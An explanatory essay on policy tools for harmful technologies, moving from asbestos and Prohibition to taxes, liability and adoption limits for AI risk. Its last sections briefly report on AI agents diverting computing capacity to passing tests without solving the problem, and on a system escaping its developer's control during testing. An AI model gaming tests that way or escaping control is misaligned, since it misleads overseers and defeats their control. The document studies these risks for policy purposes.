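Asbestos resists fire, so manufacturers put it in insulation, cement, brakes and many other products. Breathing the dust can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades later. The EPA started work on a rule in 1979 and reviewed over a hundred studies. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, with the ban taking effect in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to save about 200 lives by 2000, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

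The EPA issued its asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required it to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted that asbestos was dangerous but threw out most of the ban.

The judges objected mainly that the EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation. The law listed milder options, such as warning labels and limits on quantity. The court held that the EPA should have started with the mildest, worked out the costs and benefits of each, and banned a product only if no milder option was adequate. The EPA hadn't done these calculations because it believed no exposure to asbestos was completely safe, but the judges replied that Congress hadn't asked for zero risk.

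They also criticised the EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes. Plastic pipe could replace asbestos cement pipe, but factories make it from vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer. Older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and there was credible evidence that other materials might not stop them as well. The later trouble with HFCs shows that this criticism was fair.

On the EPA's figures, the whole ban would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, which isn't extravagant. Most of the lives saved would come from banning asbestos brakes, which was relatively cheap. But the ban on asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved, and the ban on shingles even more. The true figures are hard to know because the EPA counted only up to 2000, and a 20-year-old worker might be exposed to asbestos for decades after that. The court also faulted the EPA for this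 cutoff.

The EPA could still ban new uses of asbestos, as well as asbestos products that nobody was making any more. But according to Rothschild (2024), it stopped trying to ban chemicals under the act, which people came to see as having no practical force.

American use of asbestos collapsed anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Lawsuits and stricter workplace limits both contributed. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces modern asbestos litigation to a 1973 case that an insulation worker brought and the same appeals court decided. Claims bankrupted dozens of companies, which gave other firms a strong reason to stop using asbestos. Liability may therefore have achieved much of what the ban was meant to, but too late to protect workers who had already breathed in the dust.

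In 2016 Congress rewrote the act and removed the "least burdensome" test. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Tracing the Path to Progress*, the new powers were meant to let the EPA finally ban substances such as asbestos. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, which Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) describes as the only raw asbestos known to be imported into the country. The rule covers gaskets, replacement brakes and the diaphragms some plants use to make chlorine, with deadlines ranging from months to years.

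The new ban was nearly undone, as the old one had been. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider parts of the rule (Bursick and Hansen, 2025, *EPA to Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*), but it dropped the idea a month later. It then had to defend the rule against industry groups that thought it too strict and unions and health groups that thought it too weak.

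On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges to the rule in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. The judges found that none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed its members, so the court had no power to hear the case. The industry associations had barely addressed the question, and the one company that had sued in its own name had withdrawn.

The asbestos ban is in force, but the court never decided whether the EPA's reasoning was good enough. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court had struck down a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026). The asbestos ban may become more likely to hold over time, because companies are adapting to it. In May 2026 the industry groups dropped one of their claims because the affected firms were already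 complying with the requirement at issue.

### Alcohol

Prohibition had the strongest legal basis American law allows. The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920, though it didn't ban drinking them.

Nobody recorded how much people drank illegally, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated it from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to between 60 and 70 percent. Drinking stayed at almost the same level just after Prohibition ended in 1933, and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

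Even the later figures imply a fall in drinking of 30 to 40 percent, which is more than most carbon prices have achieved. But Prohibition may not have caused all of this fall, since drinking was already declining before 1920. Dills and Miron looked at deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, and concluded that constitutional Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by only 10 to 20 percent. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, found a modest effect and thought Prohibition might even have increased drinking.

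Drinking did not jump when Prohibition ended in 1933, which suggests that the law was no longer reducing it much, although the Depression had also left people with less to spend on alcohol.

Miron suggests a few reasons why the effect might have been small. Drinkers may not have cared much about the price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. Or prices may not have risen much, because people who were already breaking the law could cheaply avoid taxes and regulations. Miron finds some support for this last explanation in the data. Such evasion is a serious problem for a ban on selling, which works largely by making the product expensive or hard to find.

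### Why taxing a product can work better than banning it

Even when a ban raises the price of a product, it can be a wasteful way to do so. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) compares bans with taxes. The extra money that buyers pay under a tax goes to the government, whereas under a ban it covers sellers' costs of hiding, losing shipments and going to prison.

Suppose a legal product costs $10 to make and people buy 100 units at that price. The government then doubles the price, either with a $10 tax or by banning the product and pursuing the sellers. For illegal drugs, Becker and colleagues put the price elasticity of demand at about −0.5, meaning that a 1% price rise cuts purchases by about 0.5%. If that holds here, purchases fall to 71 units.

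| | No policy | $10 tax | Ban that doubles the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units bought | 100 | 71 | 71 |
| Total paid by buyers | $1,000 | $1,414 | $1,414 |
| Cost of supply | $1,000 | $707 | $1,414 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $707 | $0 |

The ban reduces use by 29 percent but increases the resources used to supply the product by 41 percent. The 29 units that people gave up were worth about $414 to them. The tax saves $293 in production costs, so it is worthwhile if each of those units would have done more than about $4 of harm. The ban adds $414 to costs, so even before paying for any police, it is worthwhile only if each unit would have done more than about $28 of harm.

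Becker and colleagues go further, concluding that if the elasticity is between zero and −1, and another unit still does society more good than harm, the government shouldn't enforce a ban at all, even if enforcement costs nothing. By contrast, some tax is worthwhile whenever the product harms others, provided the tax is free to collect.

This argument is weaker when buyers have good substitutes. If the elasticity were −2, doubling the price would cut purchases to 25 units and the cost of illegal supply would fall to $500. The ban would then be worthwhile if each unit it prevented would have done about $7 of harm. The tax would still be better, but by much less.

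The government also has to be able to collect the tax. Some sellers will go underground to avoid it, and if the tax is too high, most of them might. Becker and colleagues allow for evasion and still find that a tax can reduce use further than the best affordable enforcement of a ban. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that bans can be easier to enforce, but Becker and colleagues reply that finding the illegal product is often the expensive part. Drugs are expensive to find, but something that only a large factory can make is much less so.

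The calculation also treats punishment as a waste of resources, which makes sense for prison but less so for fines, since the government keeps the money. Both policies in the table leave people using 71 units. That might be tolerable for alcohol, where a third less drinking means less disease and fewer accidents. But if each unit does far more harm than good, a policy that leaves most of the activity in place has failed, and the same model can justify strict enforcement.

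### Why some bans held and others didn't

| | Leaded petrol, 1996 | Asbestos, 1989 | Chrysotile, 2024 | Alcohol, 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Good and cheap | Good for some uses | Mostly good, some slow to install | Few that drinkers wanted |
| Suppliers | A few hundred refineries | Many manufacturers | A small remaining industry | Anyone with a still |
| Detecting violations | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Hard |
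| Consent | Wide | Industry opposed it | Some industry opposition | Weakened over time |
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | EPA rule | EPA rule under a stronger law | Constitutional amendment |
| Result | Held | Mostly struck down | In force | Repealed |

Four bans are too few to measure how much each feature matters, but the availability of substitutes probably matters most. Drivers wanted petrol, but few cared whether it contained lead, and in the mid-1980s the EPA put the real cost of doing without lead at about two cents a gallon. Drinkers, by contrast, wanted the alcohol itself. How easily users could switch to a substitute also helps to explain the smuggling of CFCs.

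Concentrated supply makes violations easier to detect. The EPA could check the lead use refineries reported against the sales of the few companies that made the additive. No similar check existed for alcohol, which people could make at home from sugar and yeast. Even with lead, cheating became a bigger problem when hundreds of small blenders joined the market.

Public consent matters most when a ban depends on ordinary people to obey it and report violations. Prohibition had enough support in 1919 for three-quarters of the states to ratify it, but millions of people still bought alcohol. Buyers and sellers both wanted the illegal sales, so neither had a reason to call the police. The ban on leaded petrol required very little change from the public, because by 1996 most drivers were already using unleaded.

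A strong legal basis can keep a ban in law without making people comply with it. Prohibition was part of the US Constitution, and people broke it anyway. The 1989 US asbestos ban failed in court before most of it took effect, so it is little evidence of whether companies would have obeyed. Its defeat does show that a legal loss can delay regulation for decades, since the next broad asbestos ban came 33 years later.

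The successful bans were also easier than the others because they came when little use remained. By 1996 hardly any leaded petrol was still in use, and by 2024 asbestos use had fallen by more than 99 percent from its peak. Both bans prevented a return to the old levels, but other policies had already caused most of the decline. The CFC phase-out is better evidence that a ban can end a thriving industry, because CFC production was still rising when governments agreed to cut it.

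## Can taxes and subsidies redirect the path a technology takes?

Leaded petrol and CFCs were easier to give up than alcohol because people had something else to use. Somebody had to develop those substitutes, and companies mostly develop what they expect to sell. So besides changing how much of a product people buy today, a tax or subsidy can change what engineers work on, and therefore what people will be able to buy in 20 years.

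A tax can reduce how much people use a technology without changing which version they use. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of designs for nuclear reactors. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reports that heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run than light-water ones and were probably safer. But the US Navy developed light-water reactors for its submarines, private companies built on that work, and other designs fell behind. Regulators then reinforced the choice. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", according to Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. A tax on nuclear power would have led to fewer reactors, but they would still have been light-water reactors.

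An engineer who improves the leading design starts from a better machine and can sell the improvement to more customers, so the leading design attracts more engineers. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) argues that companies will put too much research into a technology that harms outsiders if nobody makes them pay for the harm. A government that can measure the harm can correct this without guessing which inventions will succeed.

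### How a temporary policy could have a permanent effect

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) shows when a government can permanently redirect research toward cleaner technology. In its model, the economy makes one final product from a clean input and a dirty input, such as electricity from wind and from coal. Each period, every scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines. A successful scientist improves one machine by a fixed percentage and profits from it for one period, after which others can build on it.

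The more advanced input offers scientists better machines to start from and, if buyers switch easily, a larger market. The less advanced input is more expensive, so an improvement to it sells for more. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch. If it is 3, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of the dirty input raises the ratio of clean to dirty use by about 33 percent. If it is 0.5, the ratio rises by only about five percent. The relative reward for clean research is roughly:

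Profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (Ac / Ad)^((1 − α) × (ε − 1))

- Ac and Ad are the productivity of clean and dirty machines.
- α is the share of income that goes to machines, about one third.
- ε is the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones and ε is 3. Clean research then earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty machines and the productivity gap widens. (This calculation ignores progress during the period and assumes both kinds of research are equally likely to succeed.) Dirty production damages the environment and, without a policy, keeps growing until environmental quality falls to zero, from which it can never recover.

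A subsidy that made clean research about two and a half times as profitable would lead the scientists to switch to it. Clean machines would then improve while dirty ones stayed the same. Once the clean machines were far enough ahead, clean research would pay better even without the subsidy, so the government could end it.

Moving research to clean technology doesn't necessarily end the pollution. If ε is 3, each doubling of clean productivity eventually halves dirty production. If ε is 1.25, each doubling eventually raises dirty production by about 12 percent, because better clean technology makes the whole economy richer and clean inputs don't replace enough of the dirty ones. Dirty production eventually falls only if ε is above 1.5. Below that, the government has to restrict it permanently. If ε is less than one, the economy needs both inputs together, and the only way to prevent disaster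 is to stop economic growth.

Delaying the switch to clean technology increases the output lost in making it, because dirty technology keeps improving. Delay adds more to this loss when the inputs are good substitutes, because the economy then relies mostly on the better input, and improving the worse one adds little until it catches up. Suppose research improves machines by 10 percent each period and dirty machines are twice as productive as clean ones. With ε at 3, the economy needs three periods of clean research to reach the output that one period of dirty research would have given. With ε at 10, it needs seven. If the government waits until dirty machines are four times as productive, the economy needs five periods with ε at 3 and 15 with ε at 10.

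Acemoglu and colleagues also fitted the model roughly to data on energy and the climate. They didn't estimate the elasticity but tried three values. These are the results under the best policy, if people discount the future by one percent a year:

| Elasticity | Clean inputs pass 50% | Clean inputs pass 90% | Peak warming | Cost of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Year 10 | Year 30 | 1.8°C | 6.0% of consumption |
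| 5 | Year 25 | Year 60 | 2.4°C | 0.6% |
| 3 | Year 115 | Year 170 | 8.0°C | 0.05% |

In the last row, the best policy already keeps most research on the dirty path for 45 years, so another ten years of delay does almost no extra harm. That policy also allows 8°C of warming in a model where disaster comes at 9.2°C. Only a planner who knew exactly where the threshold was could sensibly choose it. With a discount rate of 0.1 percent, clean research starts at once and warming peaks at 3.3°C. So even an elasticity well above 1.5 doesn't guarantee a quick or safe switch.

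In the model, the best policy combines a tax, which reduces pollution now, with a research subsidy, which changes what people invent. A tax alone can also redirect research, but it has to be much higher, and relying on it costs the equivalent of 0.9 to 4.4 percent of consumption. Even if only some countries act, inventions that spread across borders may make clean technology good enough for poorer countries to adopt without a policy of their own. Free trade can undo this by shifting polluting production to countries without a policy.

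### How fuel prices changed car research

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested these ideas on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out minor inventions, they included only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their main analysis covers 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

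Aghion and colleagues had no worldwide carbon tax to study, so they used fuel prices, which differ between countries largely because of tax. A rise in German fuel prices matters more to a company that expects to sell many cars in Germany. They inferred where each company expected to sell cars from where it had sought patents before 1986. If a company had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, they gave American prices twice the weight of German ones, before adjusting for the size of each economy. They then compared changes in each company's patents with changes in the fuel prices it faced, controlling for worldwide trends and lasting differences between companies.

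When fuel prices were 10 percent higher, companies filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones the following year. Patents for more efficient ordinary engines showed no clear change. This makes sense because expensive fuel makes an efficient engine more valuable but petrol cars less attractive.

A company's past research also affected what it patented next. A company with a 10 percent larger stock of dirty patents later filed almost six percent more dirty patents, but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. Companies also did more clean research when their inventors worked in countries where other companies were doing it.

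Aghion and colleagues used these estimates to simulate the years after 2005. With fuel prices unchanged, the stock of clean knowledge didn't catch up with the dirty stock until well after 2030. With a permanent 40 percent price rise, it caught up in 2020, but with a 10 percent rise it still didn't catch up until after 2030. In the simulation, the tendency to build on past work held clean research back at first, then sped it up once prices had risen.

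The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. With one alternative statistical method, the estimated effect on clean patents was small and statistically insignificant. When the researchers looked at fuel taxes instead of total fuel prices, a 10 percent higher tax was associated with 4 percent more clean patents and about 2 percent fewer dirty ones. A smaller effect makes sense because taxes are only part of the price, but a government planning a tax should use these smaller figures.

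The study also found no measurable effect of government research subsidies on clean patents. Most of that money went to fuel efficiency, where patents increased, so the result is weak evidence against subsidies for clean cars. Still, the car data provide no support for the subsidy half of the policy derived from the 2009 model.

### When nobody yet knows which path is harmful

In the car study it was clear which technology was dirty, but people may learn whether a new technology is harmful only by using it. Gans models this over two periods with two competing technologies, A and B, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Some industries are better suited to A and others to B.

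Suppose each advance makes a technology worth another $10 to its user, and a harmful technology does $12 of damage to other people. Technology A has advanced once and turned out to be harmful. Using it now loses society $2, but after another advance it would be worth $20 to its user, a net gain to society of $8. So it can make sense to continue research on a technology that everyone knows is harmful.

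Gans ranks four policies from worst to best: a research ban, a ban on use, a tax and liability. Under a research ban, no one can improve A, but people keep using the harmful version. A ban on use prevents this harm but removes any reason to improve A. A $12 tax also stops people from using the present version, but it still rewards a developer who makes A good enough to be worth the tax.

Liability does better than the tax because it also covers B. Suppose A has now made its second advance and B its first, so B is worth $10 and has a 40 percent chance of doing $12 of damage. B's expected value to society is $5.20, compared with $8 for A. But Gans assumes that the government can tax only a technology that has already proved harmful, so B is untaxed. A user who is equally suited to both gets $8 from A after tax and $10 from B, and chooses B. Under liability, the user has to consider the risk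 of a lawsuit over B. Even if a court could take no more than the $10 that B is worth, the expected payment would be $4. The user would then expect only $6 from B and choose A.

Liability has no such advantage if the government can tax B at its expected harm of $4.80. Gans shows that taxing each technology at its expected harm gives the best result, at least under one assumption about how research effort affects the chance of success. The case for liability over taxes therefore depends on what governments can tax in practice. Taxing a product for harm that nobody has yet seen would be politically difficult but not impossible.

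The ranking also depends on users being able to pay for the harm they cause, because limited liability leaves them little reason to avoid very large harm. Gans's main results cover only harm no greater than the value of two advances. If the harm is greater, no advance in the model can make a harmful technology worth using, and Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for a ban.

The argument for continuing research on a harmful technology assumes that the harm stays the same as the technology improves. If harm grows in proportion to quality, a technology that isn't worth using now won't be worth using later either. AI seems closer to this second case, since an agent that can carry out longer plans can also do more damage.

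Finally, everyone in the model can change course in the second period at no cost. Gans leaves irreversible decisions to future work, although the reactor example shows how expensive switching can be. If the first clear evidence of harm is a catastrophe, people cannot use that evidence to make a better choice later.

Bryan and Teodoridis, who generally prefer liability to bans, describe a proposal by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman for when harms are irreversible and likely to be similar across industries, and taxes can't differ by industry. In that case, a government may want to keep the technology out of high-risk uses until safer uses suggest that it is harmless. For example, it could keep AI out of nuclear plants until companies have shown elsewhere that they can control it. This is sensible for accidents at a particular site, but it offers much less protection against a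 system that could cause a catastrophe from an ordinary office computer.

### Could safer AI replace riskier AI?

Some AI researchers want to speed up safer technologies and slow down dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while paying for research on AI safety and biosafety. There is a case for starting early, because safety features cost more to add near the end of a system's development. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also cites an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in development.

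*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that an international body restrict the way companies now train large models. The body would first try to build provably safe systems that match existing ones, and would stop if it couldn't prove they were safe. A softer policy would tax general autonomous agents and subsidise the alternatives. Whether either policy could last depends on how well safer systems could provide what people want from such agents.

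The most familiar alternative is narrow tools, which do one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both foundation models and AI agents in physics, biology and earth science, so scientists are working with both. But we can't infer from this how much they would lose without the agents.

A more ambitious alternative is a general system that answers questions but doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes one called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The system would have no lasting goals, and its only action would be calculating probabilities. LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea, compares Scientist AI to a scientific theory, which describes the world without favoring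 any outcome.

There is more evidence about the safety of AI predictors than about their usefulness. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical safety case for such a predictor, by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A proof of this kind could show that a predictor has no reason to deceive people, but not that companies would buy it instead of an agent.

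Models that are easier to inspect are another possibility. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that people are more confident adopting systems that are trustworthy by design, so safety could help sales. Bryan and Teodoridis add that companies may make AI easier to control simply because they are competing to sell better coding assistants. They also see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with users' wishes. If so, a subsidy for small, simple models might support the wrong path, much as reactor regulation did.

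How well these alternatives can replace agents probably depends on the task. Suppose an agent does a job for $50, while a question-answering system costs $5 but leaves an hour of work for a person who earns $60 an hour. The safer option costs $65 in total, so a tax of a little over $15 would make the buyer switch. If it leaves 20 hours of work instead, it costs $1,205, and the tax has to be more than $1,155. For diagnosis, forecasting or scientific advice, people mostly want the answer, so a modest tax might be enough. Customers who want to hand over weeks of work are buying the autonomy itself, as drinkers were buying alcohol, so agents that can do longer jobs will be harder to replace.

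The main objection to relying on safer kinds of AI is that the risky path may also be the most profitable. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* accepts that safer designs carry a "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance or profit, and that internet access and more computing power make systems more attractive to buyers. It also acknowledges that there was little evidence for safer designs when the paper appeared in 2023. Higher profits on the risky path don't make redirection impossible, since the dirty path is also the most profitable at the start of the 2009 model. But the higher those profits are, the larger the tax or subsidy has to be, and it could be enormous for a company that expects to dominate the market for agents.

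A temporary policy may not have a lasting effect on AI even if it works at first. In the 2009 model, scientists stay on the clean path because progress there does little to improve dirty machines. Different kinds of AI system, however, share chips, data and training methods, and a better question-answering system could become part of a better agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recognises that Scientist AI might acquire the properties of an agent, either by accident or because somebody modifies it. Shared knowledge makes it cheaper for companies to switch to safer systems, and also to switch back when the subsidy ends.

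Shifting most research to safer technology also helps less with AI than with the climate. Emissions can fall a long way if 90 percent of car research becomes clean, but if 90 percent of AI research moves to safer systems, the remaining 10 percent could still produce a catastrophic one. Better alternatives would still make strict limits easier to accept, because people would lose less by giving up the riskiest systems. Companies may not develop those alternatives until they expect such limits, as DuPont's late search for CFC substitutes suggests.

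## Would taxes or liability deter catastrophic AI risk?

Suppose an AI project would earn its developer $10 billion but has a one percent chance of costing everyone else $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the project shouldn't go ahead unless other people gain a great deal from it. The law could make the developer pay for any damage afterwards, but that might not stop the developer from going ahead.

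A firm with $200 billion in assets can't lose more than that. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, it expects to pay $2 billion in damages, so it goes ahead with a project that would earn it $10 billion. It would hold back only if it thought a catastrophe was more than 5 percent likely. A firm that could pay the full $5 trillion in damages might go ahead too. If it puts the risk at 0.1 percent, it expects to pay $5 billion and keep the other $5 billion.

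Charging $50 billion in advance would stop both firms, because the charge doesn't depend on their assets or their beliefs about the risk. But the regulator has to know that the risk is one percent. If it also believes the risk is 0.1 percent, it will charge $5 billion, and both firms will pay and go ahead.

### Taxes when developers are optimists

Guerreiro and colleagues study this disagreement in a model with one developer and two periods. Each user gains from the developer's AI program but adds to a harm that falls on everyone, and at first nobody knows how large that harm is. The developer can release the program to everybody at once or test it on a limited group. It collects the program's full value from its users but suffers no more of the harm than one ordinary household.

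A tax on harm that has already happened works like strict liability. It gives the right result if the developer and the government agree about the risk, and fails if the developer is more optimistic. Higher damages don't reliably fix this. In the example above, a firm that believes the risk is 0.1 percent would hold back if courts more than doubled the damages. A firm that believes it is 0.01 percent would hold back only if courts multiplied the damages by more than 20, and no multiple would deter a firm that is certain its product is safe.

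A tax paid in advance avoids most of this problem, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that the ideal tax still depends on the developer's beliefs, mainly because an optimistic developer expects a test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants a bigger test than the government does. The tax would have to correct for this difference, but the government can't observe a developer's beliefs. It can't rely on developers to report them either, because pessimists would owe less tax and every developer would claim to be one.

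The model gives the best size for a test, as a share of the number of testers that would settle the question for certain:

Best size of test = (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1 / (1 − α)), up to a maximum of 1

- N is the whole population, and κ is the number of testers that would settle the question.
- Λ is the expected benefit per person of being able to release a program that passes, divided by the net harm from adding one more tester.
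- α lies between zero and one. It is low when a small test reveals nearly as much as a large one.

Suppose α is 0.5 and Λ × N / κ is 1. The best test then uses a quarter of the testers needed for certainty and has a 50 percent chance of giving an answer. If the developer's own Λ is twice as high, it will want to use all the testers needed for certainty, which will expose four times as many people to the program.

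The government can do better by controlling the test directly. If the expected harm is small enough, it allows a full release at once. Otherwise it limits the test to the best size, looks at the results, and either approves the program or orders the developer to withdraw it. The government doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the government and so will run the largest test allowed.

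One result is that if the program turns out to do more harm than good, the best tax takes all the revenue from selling it. A lower tax would stop a cautious developer, but the government can't tell who is cautious, so it has to set a tax that stops even a developer who sees no danger. Nobody sells the program at that rate, so the tax amounts to a ban.

The other result concerns releases that can't be undone, such as publishing a model that anyone can copy. The best policy for these is to permit programs whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest, because there is no later decision that a test could inform.

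These results are less hostile to taxes than they first appear. For the final release, a tax of either nothing or everything works as well as an approval system. Taxes go wrong mainly over the size of the test, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that even this has a solution, which is to confiscate the revenue of any developer that departs from the approved number of users. That is a tax in name, but it leaves the developer no more choice than a licence would. (Advance taxes did better in Gans's model, where developers and the government agree about the risk.)

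Limited liability strengthens the case for acting early. If a developer can't owe more than it earns from sales, taxes charged after the harm fail even when everyone agrees about the risk. Taxes charged in advance still prevent harmful releases, but they again lead to tests that are too large, because a developer that has already lost all its revenue to the tax pays nothing more for adding testers. The approval system still works when liability is limited.

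One objection is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the government's beliefs. If the government is wrong and the developers are right, the approval system will block useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that prices work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two roughly agree, and courts can collect damages. They think American policy rests on roughly these assumptions, since it relies on lawsuits, while the European Union bans some uses and provides for supervised tests of others.

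A bigger problem for catastrophic risk is that the model assumes harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a test on one percent of the population does one percent of the harm. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or disinformation. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. But a system that escaped its developer's control during a test might do as much harm as one with a billion users. The government would need to approve the test as well, and perhaps the training before it, to guard against that danger.

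### Slower adoption, with different taxes for different sectors

A government might also let companies develop AI while slowing its spread through the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a technology should spread when it may turn out to have disastrous uses and some industries won't be able to give it up once they adopt it. As years pass without a disaster, people can become more confident that none is coming. It therefore makes sense to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

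In one illustration, a disaster has a 20 percent chance of ever happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. It would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using AI, for as long as the sector kept using it, and half of those sectors couldn't switch back to older technology. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to bring AI to every sector if AI raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

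In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities, and faster progress therefore makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of what is at stake, so a few years' delay matters little by comparison. When the possible damage is small relative to the benefits, however, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

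Companies left alone will adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is:

Annual tax as a share of output = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) / (ρ − g)

- μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is the chance that it arrives this year if it is.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- δ is the yearly damage to society as a multiple of the sector's output, and γ is the part that the firms bear.
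- ρ is the interest rate (four percent here), and g is the technology's growth rate.

The table applies this formula to the most harmful sector in the illustration, where firms would bear about 45 percent of the damage.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Tax if AI grows 2.6% a year | Tax if AI grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 99% of output | 691% of output |
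| 20 | 8% | 42% | 291% |
| 40 | 3% | 16% | 113% |
| 60 | 1% | 6% | 42% |

With fast growth, the ideal tax exceeds 100 percent of output for over 40 years, which in practice bans AI in this sector. With slow growth, the tax starts just below 100 percent and falls steadily. This is a good argument for temporary restrictions with scheduled reviews.

The tax has to differ between sectors, which is hard to arrange. Suppose AI would do $10 of expected damage in social media, of which the platforms bear $1, and $4 in medicine, of which hospitals bear $3. If the benefits are equal, the platforms adopt AI first, although hospitals should. The right taxes are $9 for platforms and $1 for hospitals, which is the damage each would impose on others. A uniform tax delays both but can't change the order, because the platforms would still bear $2 less than the hospitals.

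If a government can't set a separate tax rate for each sector, it can use the temporary ban on high-risk uses that Bryan and Teodoridis describe. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such ban is always better than no policy, and that combining it with a uniform tax is better still. Well-set sector taxes would do at least as well, but they require the government to know a lot about the damage in each sector.

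Acemoglu and Lensman's model is about when to use AI, not whether to build it. They assume that AI's abilities grow at the same rate whatever the government does, and that people learn about the danger at the same rate even if nobody uses AI. They acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk or teach people things they couldn't learn otherwise. They also treat a disaster as a loss of output and assume that society is indifferent to risk, which is hard to defend if everyone could die. So their results are more useful for deciding when hospitals or power companies should adopt AI than deciding whether to train a dangerous model.

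### Charges on AI capacity

A tax can also apply to the computing capacity that companies give to AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which companies assign computing capacity to AI agents. An agent may divert some of this capacity from useful work to something that only looks like success, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely it is that a loss will destroy part of everyone's income.

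Markets provide some protection. When agents divert more capacity from useful AI work, that work becomes scarcer and more valuable. Because the agents also care about profit, they return some capacity to it. But each investor ignores the shared risk because they are too small to affect it, so companies in a one-sector economy install too much AI. In Pinter's illustration, they install one unit when 0.86 would be best, so a small charge would make people better off.

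With two sectors, a charge can do harm. Suppose software and consumer devices are both needed to make a final product. In the numerical example, software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 percent. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, and the software agents go back to it. A charge on device makers works in the opposite direction:

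| Change per unit of charge | Charge on software | Charge on devices | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity in software | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| AI capacity in devices | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diverted capacity | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Human welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

The charge on devices reduces the amount of AI in the economy, but it discourages the sector that uses AI well, and the agents in the other sector then divert more. This result holds only if the two sectors' products are not close substitutes. With the labour share used here, it disappears once the elasticity of substitution reaches 3.5.

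A uniform charge looks like the safer choice. It raised welfare in all 27 versions of the example that Pinter tried, but the gains were small. A charge equal to 10 percent of the average cost of installing capacity raised welfare by the same amount as a 0.047 percent rise in consumption. It may be more useful to policymakers that welfare rises when companies move a little of their spending from capacity to checking their agents' work, whereas more checking with the same capacity might not help. This suggests combining a charge on capacity with a discount for companies that check their agents thoroughly.

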